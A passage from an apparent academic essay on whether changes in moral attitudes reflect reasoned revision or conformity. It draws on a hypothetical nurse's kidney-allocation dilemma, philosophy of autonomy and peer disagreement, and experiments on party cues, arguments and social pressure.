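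The economists Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kotsadam and Dan-Olof Rooth studied Norwegian army recruits who were randomly assigned to boot camp squads with or without women. After eight weeks, men in the mixed squads were 14 percentage points more likely than other men to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones, and 8 points more likely to think that couples should share housework equally. Six months later, after the squads had split up, the differences had disappeared.

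Those effects are large for eight weeks, and they vanished much as Ana's did in the first row of the table, when she changed wards and kept her original starting point. If the men had simply learned that mixed teams work well, the lesson should have lasted longer, though they may have forgotten it or seen contrary examples. The experiment also doesn't measure how far one person's attitudes spread to another, because it changed who was in the squad, not what its members believed.

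College seems to have a more durable effect. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation* cites several studies in which changes in students' political views lasted into old age. Researchers disagree about how much of the change college itself causes, since people who go to college already differ from people who don't. Students spend years there rather than weeks, at an age when attitudes change more easily. Many of them later live and work among other graduates, which may be part of why their views last.

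### Attitudes to same-sex relations

Attitudes to same-sex relations are the clearest exception to the rule that adults seldom change their attitudes permanently. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in answers to all six of their questions about gay rights, with same-sex marriage among the strongest cases. In the World Values Survey, opinions about whether homosexuality is justifiable changed more consistently across the eight countries than opinions on any other question.

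Replacement also played a part in this. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey report a τ of about 0.67 for the United States, and say the two processes contributed fairly equally in Sweden. They emphasise the role of replacement, but by the rough calculation above, a τ of 0.67 would mean that people changing their minds produced about three-quarters of the shift in the American average. If that calculation is even roughly right, the American case is better evidence that adults can change.

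Small changes can produce a shift this large if they all go the same way. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, no question in the panels had more than 5 per cent of people changing for good. But if 2 per cent of adults come to accept same-sex marriage every two years and none of them go back, support rises by 20 points in twenty years, even without generational replacement. In most areas of opinion, changes probably cancel out or wear off instead.

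American opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a long way in the same period, but responses showed only weak signs that individuals were updating their views. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the shift mostly to younger cohorts replacing older ones. A large change in public opinion therefore doesn't prove that many individuals changed their minds.

Kiley and Vaisey suggest that gay rights were different because the issue was so prominent and political leaders were changing their own positions. Neither is the kind of influence colleagues have on each other, and the panels contain no direct test of either explanation. Klein and Stavrova found that people with extreme views changed more than moderates on most issues, but less on gay and lesbian rights, so the change on that issue may have come mainly from moderates.

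A lasting change in people's answers to these surveys also does not necessarily mean that they privately changed their minds. Once opposing same-sex marriage becomes embarrassing, an opponent may start telling interviewers that she supports it and keep saying so for years, and her answers would fit active updating.

Others may have changed sincerely, but only because the people around them did. If Ana's colleagues had shifted permanently from 0.8 to 1, she would have shifted permanently from 0.5 to 0.6 without any change in her starting point. A researcher could test for this by following people who move to places where most others disapprove of same-sex relations. Those whose attitudes depended on the people around them should drift back, as the Norwegian recruits did.

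## What separates reasoned revision from conformity

A view that lasts only while the people around someone share it looks like conformity, but it can also come from reasoned revision. If Ana has good reason to trust her colleagues' judgment, she should move toward the parent when they favour the parent, and move back if they change their minds. So an investigator can't show that Ana conformed just by showing that her colleagues influenced her.

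### Disagreement as evidence

The philosopher David Christensen (2007) imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. Each works out the shares in her head, and one gets $43 while another gets $45. The two have been right equally often in the past, and neither is more tired tonight. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in her own figure and take her friend's about as seriously as her own.

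Adam Elga proposed a general rule in the same year. Before Ana thinks about a case, she can estimate how likely she is to be right if she and Ben disagree about it. If they then disagree, she should have exactly that much confidence in her own answer, which is 50 per cent if she regards Ben as her equal. She can't justify more confidence by saying that her reasoning looks sound to her, because Ben's looks sound to him.

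Suppose Ana and Ben each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. Only Ana will be right in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of cases, and only Ben in another 16 per cent, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Both will be right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree, Ana can be about 94 per cent sure of their answer.

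Some philosophers give disagreement less weight. Thomas Kelly has argued that if Ana reasoned well from the evidence and Ben didn't, she has better grounds for her view than he has for his and need not move halfway toward it. That may be true, but it gives her little guidance, since people who have reasoned badly usually think they have reasoned well.

Elga thought his rule would seldom force people to give up their views on controversial moral questions. Two friends who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, such as whether people have souls. Each already thinks the other is wrong about those, so neither has to consider the other equally likely to be right about abortion. Critics reply that this lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them enough. In any case, Ana can't easily use this argument, because she and her colleagues agree about most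 patients.

### Fifty colleagues who copy each other

How far Ana should move also depends on how her colleagues reached their views. Suppose each of *n* colleagues estimates how many years of life a dependent child should count for, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*. If the errors of every two colleagues have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

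σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

Dividing σ² by this gives the number of independent colleagues whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 50 colleagues and a correlation of 0.2, that is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6.

| Colleagues | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
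| 500 | 500 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people's errors, so at a correlation of 0.2 a city would count for no more than five people. If Ana is as reliable as each of her 50 colleagues and her errors are unrelated to theirs, she should give her own estimate about 2 per cent of the weight when her colleagues' errors are independent of one another, and about 18 per cent when they correlate at 0.2.

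Errors correlate when people copy each other, train at the same hospital or hear the same persuasive consultant. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, because careful people working separately will also agree if the answer is clear. A colleague who spoke last still adds some evidence if she would have objected to a bad argument, but none if she was hiding her view, like the five colleagues who all publicly favoured the parent while privately favouring L.

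Ana may therefore conform too much without any wish to fit in. If she counts 50 copied opinions as 50 independent ones, she is responding to evidence but overestimating how much there is. The calculation assumes that there is a right answer. Someone who doubts that moral questions have right answers could still use it for the factual ones, such as L's chance of a successful transplant.

### Relying on others in moral matters

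Many people think that moral questions differ from others in that a person ought to work them out for herself. Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding includes being able to explain the conclusion in one's own words and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Without that understanding, Eleanor can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

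Sarah McGrath (2009) distinguishes pure moral deference from the ordinary kind. If Ana takes a surgeon's word that L's transplant has a 50 per cent chance of success, nobody objects. If she knows all the facts and takes the surgeon's word that a child should count for more than ten years of life, her deference seems odd. McGrath finds this puzzling for anyone who believes in moral facts, since people readily defer about other facts. This may be because moral experts are hard to identify. Ana can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but she can check the surgeon's moral views only against other moral views.

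David Enoch (2014) replied that refusing to defer can be self-indulgent. If Ana has good evidence that the surgeon is more likely to be right, following her own judgment exposes a patient to a greater risk of being wronged for the sake of her own moral understanding. This reply is strong when somebody has to allocate a kidney by Friday, but weaker when there is time, because Ana could defer on Friday and keep thinking afterwards. The difficulty about experts may also be less serious than it looks, because if Ana has repeatedly come to see for herself, weeks later, that the surgeon was right, she has some reason to trust the surgeon next time.

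Deference can therefore be reasonable, and the surgeon's opinion can bear on the question. The test is whether Ana would stop deferring if she learned that the surgeon was often wrong. If she would carry on because the surgeon runs the ward, she is conforming. Even if her deference is reasonable, she differs from someone persuaded by an argument, because she may be unable to say why the parent should come first or what to do about the next patient.

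### Reasons found afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, published in 2001, implies that asking Ana for her reasons will often fail to show whether she was persuaded or conformed. In this model, moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and people reason mainly afterwards, to justify a judgment they have already made. Other people can influence these judgments by giving reasons, which work mostly by prompting a new intuition, or just by making their own judgments known.

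On Tuesday, Ana might see her colleagues' faces when someone mentions the parent's children and immediately feel that the parent should have the kidney. On her way home, she thinks about what losing a parent does to a child. By Wednesday she has a strong argument and sincerely reports that it changed her mind, but she thought of it only after her mind had changed.

Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Many still condemned it after the interviewer had answered each of their reasons. Haidt took this to show that the reasons hadn't produced the judgment. Edward Royzman and his colleagues later found that many people don't believe the siblings would escape harm, in which case their original reasons still applied. The study is therefore weaker evidence for Haidt's conclusion than it seemed.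 Haidt also allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment against their first intuition, though he thinks it is rare.

Even if he is right about how Ana's change began, her argument might now sustain it. Suppose she learns on Thursday that the parent's children are in their forties and live abroad. If she goes back to L, her preference depended on the children's needs by Thursday, whatever had caused it on Tuesday. If she keeps the preference and looks for a new argument, it probably never depended on them.

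### A model in which different properties come to matter

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe this sort of change more exactly. In their model, a person ranks options by those of their properties that motivate her at the time. The set of these properties is her motivational state, *M*. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same while *M* changes. She weakly prefers option *x* to option *y* exactly when the weighing relation ranks *x*'s properties in *M* at least as high as *y*'s properties in *M*.

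Suppose three properties might motivate Ana: gaining more years of life, having dependent children, and being the ward's choice. Her weighing relation is

{children} > {ward's choice} > {years} > ∅,

where ∅ means having none of the properties that motivate her.

| Properties that motivate Ana | L's | The parent's | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | {years} | ∅ | L |
| Years and children | {years} | {children} | The parent |
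| Years and ward's choice | {years} | {ward's choice} | The parent |

Ana's preference can reverse without her learning anything new or changing how she weighs things. Everyone knew on Monday that the parent had children, but Ana wasn't thinking about children then. Dietrich and List argue that such changes can't always be treated as the result of new information, partly because a person would need to have assigned probabilities to possibilities that had never occurred to her.

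The model rests on two assumptions. If two options have the same motivating properties, the person is indifferent between them. And if a new property starts to motivate her but neither option has it, her preference between those options stays the same. Dietrich and List prove that someone whose preferences meet both conditions acts as if she had a single weighing relation, provided the possible motivational states are suitably related. (Whenever two states are possible, the state containing only what they share must be possible too.)

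They also allow some properties to crowd out others. Richard Titmuss compared paid blood donation in the United States with unpaid donation in Britain and suggested that people who think about the money may stop thinking about the good they are doing. A ward meeting could have a similar effect if Ana focused so much on what her colleagues wanted that she forgot about the patients.

The standard version of the model has trouble representing someone who had no preference at all on Monday. If nothing motivates her, she counts as indifferent between L and the parent. Strohmaier and Messerli note that the model doesn't cover preferences that a person gains or loses. Dietrich and List say their approach could extend to incomplete preferences, but they don't develop that extension.

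The greater difficulty is that the model fits reasoned revision and conformity equally well. A colleague may have made children matter to Ana by describing a real child's grief, or Ana may have wanted to belong and so begun to notice what her colleagues noticed. Either explanation would produce the second row of the table. Properties can come to motivate someone "consciously or otherwise", and Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to explain how.

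They distinguish right reasons from wrong ones by adding a separate standard for which properties ought to motivate a person and how she ought to weigh them. If an investigator declared that being the ward's choice should never count, the third row would describe a preference held for the wrong reason. But under that rule, Ana's reason would be wrong even if she was sensibly treating her colleagues' view as evidence. Her reason in the second row would be right even if she had started thinking about children only to fit in. To deal with that last case, an investigator has to look at how the preference arose.

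### Sour grapes and hidden causes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, yet if society should satisfy people's wants, he loses nothing by going without. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Ana might form one if the ward always gave the kidney to the parent whatever she said, and she gradually decided that L's extra years wouldn't have been worth much.

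Elster thought that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but that character planning, his term for deliberately adjusting one's wants to what is possible, need not. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never properly explained the difference. It can't simply be that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, since people also become hungry unconsciously, and hunger doesn't threaten their autonomy.

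Colburn proposes covert influence as the explanation. An influence is covert if it must stay hidden from the person in order to explain her preference. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and someone in the audience leaves wanting ice cream and thinks she wants it because it is delicious. If she finds out about the frames, she may lose the desire, or she may find other reasons to keep it. In both cases, the frames alone no longer give her a desire for ice cream. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

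This captures one common form of conformity well. If Ana thinks she switched for the children's sake, but really did so because she wanted her colleagues to like her, the cause probably has to stay hidden to keep working. It fits other cases less well, such as a nurse who knowingly adopts the ward's outlook for a quiet life. Colburn would call that character planning, and it may leave her autonomy intact, but the nurse's wish for peace doesn't weaken L's claim to the kidney. Another nurse may discover that she has been conforming and carry on without minding. The influence on her was never covert, although the same pressure would have been covert in a colleague who prided herself on thinking independently.

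In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey defends some adaptation because people are happier without wants they can't satisfy. He thinks the fox went wrong by forming a false belief about the grapes, and that it would not have been irrational to stop wanting them. That defence seems right for grapes, but it doesn't apply to moral preferences. Ana might well be happier if she stopped minding about L, but her happiness has no bearing on who should get the kidney. If she concludes from the hopelessness of L's case that L's claim is weak, she makes the fox's mistake.

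### Whether the person would accept how it arose

John Christman suggested asking whether the person herself would object to the way her desire developed. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so a test can't demand preferences free of outside influence. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's three conditions. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

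1. she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance; and
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

If Ana could watch a film of the past year, she would see her view gradually move toward the parent. She would probably be content if the film showed her learning about bereaved children, but she might be appalled if it showed her view moving a little each time the senior consultant frowned.

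Christman's test relies heavily on the second condition. He points out that someone's brainwashers could give her a coherent set of desires, so coherence alone is not enough. She might also watch the film calmly because they had taught her to approve of what they did. The test excludes her only if we can recognise that training as inhibiting reflection, but ordinary life on a ward has no clear line between training people and dulling their judgment.

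Mele also noticed that the third condition concerns only reflection on how the desire developed, so Ana could have acquired a preference sensibly years ago and be keeping it now for no good reason. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later discussed the worry that such accounts demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

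The test also depends on what the person accepts. A new nurse might want the ward to shape her views because she thinks people learn a profession that way. Christman accepts that someone can autonomously choose to have her preferences formed in an unusual way. The nurse's preference would then be her own in his sense, but it still might not depend on anything about the patients.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), which responds to his argument, concedes that philosophers agree on very little about what is wrong with such preferences.

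Breakey's example of Amy helps show why someone might side with Dorsey. Her parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and would lose something important if anyone stopped her playing. Her preference has a bad history, but it seems to be hers now. The philosopher Donald Bruckner would ask only whether she would endorse it if she examined it today.

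The history of a moral preference may still be useful evidence about it, even if that history isn't what makes the preference good or bad. If Ana moved toward the parent each time the consultant frowned, we have less reason to think she was responding to the patients' needs, since the frowns would have moved her whatever the needs were. But once she has examined the case properly and would change her answer if the facts changed, we can infer much less from her history.

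### The regress argument

All of these proposals rely on the person's own judgment at some point, and other people shaped that judgment too. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If her higher-order preference settles the matter, her upbringing wins. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* uses a similar example to ask whether the values people use to endorse other values need endorsement themselves. Applied to Ana, the argument goes like this:

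1. Ana's change of view is her own only if she approves of it by some standard.
2. The approval counts only if that standard is also her own.
3. By the first premise, the standard is her own only if she approves of it by some further standard.
4. She doesn't have infinitely many standards, and a standard can't earn authority by approving itself, directly or in a circle. So she must eventually reach one that she hasn't approved.
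5. She got that last standard from her parents, her teachers and the people around her.
6. A standard that she absorbed from others without approving it is not her own.
7. So neither the last standard nor anything that depends on it is her own, and her most careful revision is conformity at one remove.

The sixth premise is probably the weakest. Copp points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without the influence of family, friends and culture, people might have no values at all. Children don't choose their values autonomously, but in his view socialisation turns them into agents capable of autonomy. If so, Ana can't complain that her upbringing took away her independence, because she had none before it.

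A comparison with arithmetic supports the view that reasoned revision differs from conformity even when people learn how to reason from others. Ana learned from teachers how to check a sum, but checking a sum is still different from copying a neighbour's answer. The comparison is limited, because people from almost anywhere who check the same sum get the same result, while careful people from two hospitals with different traditions might examine Ana's case and approve opposite changes.

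In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes a related dilemma. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about, but if they don't, she didn't bring the change about. Callard answers that a person can work toward a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, and that her early efforts make sense in light of the value she is trying to acquire. Ana, for example, might sit with bereaved families because she suspects she has been undervaluing something she can't yet name. This seems a realistic description of how some people change, but people can also aspire to bad values.

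The regress argument therefore still leaves a difference between reasoned revision and conformity, but it limits what an investigator can claim. The investigator can ask whether Ana changed her view in response to the considerations, given her own standards for what counts as a consideration. Other people have influenced all of those standards, so the investigator can't test her change against standards of hers that are independent of other people.

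### Four tests and how each can fail

If Ana revised her view for reasons, the change should normally have four features that an investigator could check for.

**A reasoned revision should survive privacy and delay.** If Ana changed her view because of what a child suffers on losing a parent, that reason still holds after her colleagues have gone home, and it will still hold next month. If she goes back to L as soon as nobody is watching, she was probably complying. But a nurse who adopted the ward's view to belong may come to see it as part of who she is, and hold it privately for thirty years without ever weighing it. A change of view based on a good argument can also fade if Ana forgets the argument.

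**A reasoned revision should survive if the people on each side swap views.** Suppose the investigator finds a case that divides the hospital, and tells Ana about some of the people on each side. If she favours whichever patient the popular staff favour, her preference isn't based on anything about the patients. But if the surgeons have followed hundreds of recipients for years, and she changes her view when they change theirs, she may be relying on the best evidence she has. The test works better if the groups differ only in something unrelated to their judgment, such as how much Ana likes them. Even then, she may like people partly because she has found them sensible.

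**Reasoned revision should follow the quality of the argument.** The investigator could give some staff a sound argument for the parent, and others a flawed one of the same length from the same speaker. People who revise for reasons should move more after the sound one. But on a ward that admires clear thinking, an anxious newcomer would soon learn to win approval by accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones, and she would pass this test for as long as her colleagues rewarded her for doing so. The investigator must also decide which moral arguments are sound, and people who disagree about the kidney will often disagree about that too.

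**A reasoned revision should extend to similar cases.** If Ana now thinks that a child's need for a parent matters, it should also matter to her when two patients need the last bed in intensive care. This resembles what Hills means by understanding. But someone who has merely memorised "parents first" will also apply it to the bed, and more reliably than someone who thinks about each case. A parent whose children are grown up and independent makes a better test, because the rule still favours that parent but the reason for it no longer applies. Even then, Ana's colleagues may have taught her this exception along with the rule.

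Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, because most of these counterexamples would pass one test but fail another. The nurse who adopted a view to belong may ignore a good argument against it, and the newcomer who wants approval may change her answers in private. But someone who trained on this ward at twenty, and learned there which facts matter and which arguments are good, could pass all four tests. So could someone who trained elsewhere and reached the opposite conclusion, and if Copp is right, both may be revising for reasons.

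The tests also depend on what Ana would have done in other circumstances, which no one can observe directly. She can't hear both the sound argument and the flawed one for the first time, so researchers have to compare groups of people, and what they learn about the groups may not be true of her.

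## Experiments that try to tell reasons from social pressure

On her ward, Ana usually encounters her colleagues' votes, arguments and approval together. Researchers have tried to present people with only one of these at a time, so that each experiment rules out at least some explanations for a change of mind.

### Opinions without arguments

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) showed people how others had judged a dilemma but not why. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One writer hadn't told their partner that they were a millionaire. Forum users had posted 54,827 verdicts on the dilemmas.

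Each of the 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and said how sure they were on a four-point scale. The researchers decided at random what each participant would learn about the forum's verdicts before judging each dilemma again. Some learned how many forum users agreed and disagreed with them, some learned how many users on each side sounded certain, and some learned both. A control group learned neither and chose a topic label for the dilemma instead.

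Chen and colleagues call a judgment weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less sure of it, and strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became surer. Participants who started at the top of the confidence scale couldn't become surer, so the last column of the table covers only the 1,924 judgments that started below the top. The other columns cover all 4,318 judgments. The percentages are shares of judgments, not of people.

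| What participants saw | Weakened | Verdict changed (part of "weakened") | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| How others had split | 15.9% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

Some people changed their verdict within minutes without learning anything about other people's views. After subtracting these changes, seeing how others were split changed the verdict in about 6 of every 100 judgments. The rest of the effect was on confidence, which rose more often than it fell.

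People who learned that most forum users disagreed with them weakened 27.3 per cent of their judgments, compared with 7.9 per cent for people who learned that most users agreed. In the researchers' model, each extra 10 points of disagreement multiplied the odds of weakening by about 1.6. Some of the weakening may be regression to the mean, since people who misread a dilemma would often end up in the minority. Comparing the people who learned that most users disagreed with control participants whose verdicts were also in the minority would show how much.

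When participants saw only how certain each side was, they weakened 18.5 per cent of their judgments if the other side sounded more certain. If their own side sounded at least as certain, they weakened 5.3 per cent, the same as the control group. When they also saw the split, their opponents' certainty no longer had a clear effect, but they still tended to weaken their judgments less when their own side was more certain.

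Chen and colleagues suggest that the confidence of like-minded people may help minorities resist majority pressure, but the evidence about minorities is weak. Among participants who saw both kinds of information and were in the minority, 18.1 per cent of judgments weakened when their own side was at least as certain and 20.3 per cent when it was less certain, not a significant difference. Only people in the majority clearly responded to their own side's certainty, with 4.0 per cent of judgments weakening when it was at least as certain and 11.7 per cent when it was less certain.

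Participants could also explain their second answer, and they gave usable explanations for 64 per cent of judgments. A language model sorted these into types of reasoning. Among people who had seen information about the forum, the share of explanations that gave its opinion as a reason was:

- 31 to 50 per cent for weakened judgments, depending on what the participants had seen;
- 46 to 64 per cent for strengthened judgments;
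- 7 to 9 per cent for unchanged judgments, where another 12 to 14 per cent dismissed the forum's opinion as irrelevant.

The first two ranges come from only 66 to 112 explanations per condition, and people who chose to write one may differ from people who didn't.

The researchers label this kind of reasoning "conformity", but one of their examples of it is "Lots of people disagreed, so I became unsure." Christensen would recommend much the same response to the friends who disagree about a restaurant bill. The label therefore covers both informational and normative influence, and we can't tell from the percentages how common each was. We can't tell from participants' personalities either. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility, which includes recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong, changed their views more in both directions, as people who treat opinions as evidence might. But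 participants who said they usually depend on others when making decisions also weakened their views more.

Other people's arguments can't explain these changes, because participants didn't see any. Fear of disapproval probably doesn't explain them either, since the forum's users would never learn what participants had answered. A participant may still have disliked being in a minority, even in private. Or the forum's split may have prompted her to reconsider the dilemma and notice something she had missed, which would then be her reason for changing her answer. The experiment also can't show whether any of the changes lasted longer than a few minutes.

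### The same policy with a different party behind it

Another way to isolate social influence is to keep a proposal the same and change who supports it. Political scientists call information about a party's position a party cue. Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), gave American students with strong political views a made-up news report about a welfare programme. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, along with food stamps, housing subsidies and job training. In the stringent version, the family received $250 a month and little else. Half of the reports said that 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the programme, and the other half reversed the figures.

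On a seven-point scale, liberal students gave the programme 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if they opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if they didn't. Neither group's ratings depended directly on how generous the programme was, although the students could tell the versions apart. In a second experiment, liberals who read nothing about the parties gave the generous programme 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. Liberals who read about the parties gave the stringent programme 5.00 when Democrats backed it, and the generous one 3.20 when Republicans did.

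These reports also quoted politicians, so students who read about different supporters also read different arguments. Cohen therefore ran a version with 29 liberals that gave only the percentages and asked for unsigned answers in sealed envelopes. The generous programme scored 5.20 when the report didn't mention the parties and 4.07 when it said that Democrats opposed it. The policy was the same for everyone, so its content can't explain the drop, and the sealed envelopes make compliance unlikely.

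Students could have followed their party out of loyalty, or because they took its position as evidence. In the last experiment, 49 liberals read about a job training programme. Those who were told that Democrats opposed it thought more about menial work and low pay, and less about good training and good wages, though the description was the same. They seem to have concluded that the programme was worse than it sounded, which is a sensible inference for someone who trusts the party to share her values and to know more about the programme. Ana might similarly suspect that her colleagues know something about L that isn't on the form. But someone who only wanted to agree with her party would also imagine a programme worth opposing, and she would list the same thoughts.

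The students mostly denied that their party had influenced them. In the first experiment they rated its influence at 3.25 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for the details of the policy. Cohen's conclusion that people are blind to group influence may be too strong. In three of his experiments, students who had read about the parties' positions rated the parties' influence about half a point higher than students who hadn't. None of these differences was significant, but the samples had only 28 to 54 people and the differences were all in the same direction. The students may have noticed part of the influence and underestimated the rest.

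Later studies found similar effects outside the psychology classroom. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) used real statements by Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found that Finnish voters' views on welfare shifted when the parties they preferred introduced reforms. But parties also argue for their reforms, so the Finnish result can't separate the influence of the party from the influence of its reasons.

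In *Updating amidst Disagreement*, Anthony Fowler and William Howell found that people judging a policy take into account the other party's position as well as their own party's, at least when they know their own party's view and can answer on a continuous scale. Hertz (2021) repeated the experiment and also found that people responded to cues from both parties. If loyalty were the whole explanation, the other party's support would put people off a policy or leave them unmoved, so these results are some of the better evidence that people treat party cues partly as information.

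### Party cues and arguments together

Even if people follow their party partly out of loyalty, they may still listen to reasons. Suppose an argument against a policy lowers support by 5 points among people who don't know their leader's position. If loyalty makes people less open to arguments, the same argument should lower support by less, perhaps 1 point, among people who have just learned that their leader supports the policy. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages, with Trump and Joe Biden as the leaders.

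The leaders' positions changed people's attitudes but, according to MIT Sloan (2023), didn't make people ignore or discount opposing arguments. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under several further checks.

Rand writes in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the cue (a leader's view) and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. The experiment gives better support for the claim that the two influences were separate than for the claim that people treated both as evidence. Their effects would add up in the same way if the argument changed people's minds by giving them a reason and the cue changed them through loyalty. We can rule out the idea that knowing a leader's view stopped these people from responding to arguments, but we still don't know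 why the leader's view moved them.

*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) came closer to answering that question. Two large experiments tested whether party cues influence people less when they have more information about a policy or think harder about it. More information weakened the cues' influence, but more effort by itself did not. We would expect this result if people use their party's position as a substitute for facts they lack, since thinking harder doesn't supply those facts.

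NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) introduces the finding by asking when voters think for themselves. But people can also infer from a policy's details which side their group would take. A liberal who reads that a programme is generous may support it because she knows liberals support such programmes. She would then need the party label less, but she would be no more independent of her party. The finding is also in some tension with Cohen's, because his students had plenty of detail and followed their party anyway. He had selected students with strong partisan views, and his samples were small, which may account for some of the difference.

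### Arguments without a visible majority

An experimenter can also leave out the group and supply only reasons. Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Reasons for the other option changed more minds than reasons for the chosen one, but the difference was small, and most people kept their first choice whatever they read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

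Participants saw no majority to follow, so the small difference between the groups probably comes from the reasons. The researchers attribute the low rate of change partly to biased evaluation, and they may be right, but participants may also have already considered the reasons they read. If Ana had weighed the parent's children against L's extra years before she chose L, reading that the parent has children gives her no reason to switch. She would also naturally rate that reason below the one she acted on. Testing whether people resist reasons requires giving them reasons they haven't already considered.

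Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups for *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). One group studied the ethics of eating meat and the other studied charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant.

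In a later questionnaire of 1,032 students, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

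The receipts make it hard to explain the result as students merely telling their teachers what they wanted to hear, since a student could have given the expected answer and still bought meat. But the students had discussed meat with classmates, and may have eaten with some of them afterwards. They may also have been responding to facts about farms, to the video, or to a sense that respectable people were giving up meat. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference.

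Their follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, removed one of these possibilities. All 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, but only half watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't, so the footage isn't needed to change opinions. Receipts were available for only 113 students. The share of their larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while it stayed the same among other students who hadn't had the lesson. The fall may have been bigger among those who saw the film, but it is hard to tell with so few students.

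Both studies kept the group discussion, so neither can separate the effect of the argument from the influence of other students. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran a contest to write a philosophical argument that would persuade strangers to give to charity. They tested the entries on participants who read them alone online and could donate part of a possible bonus. People who read the winning argument gave more on average than people in a control group. It seems that a written argument can affect what people do without pressure from classmates, though readers may still have felt that the researchers expected a donation.

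### Defending a view one never expressed

These researchers would learn more if they could rely on people to explain why they changed their minds, but Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a reason to be careful with such explanations. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey attached to a clipboard. One statement was that the government should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

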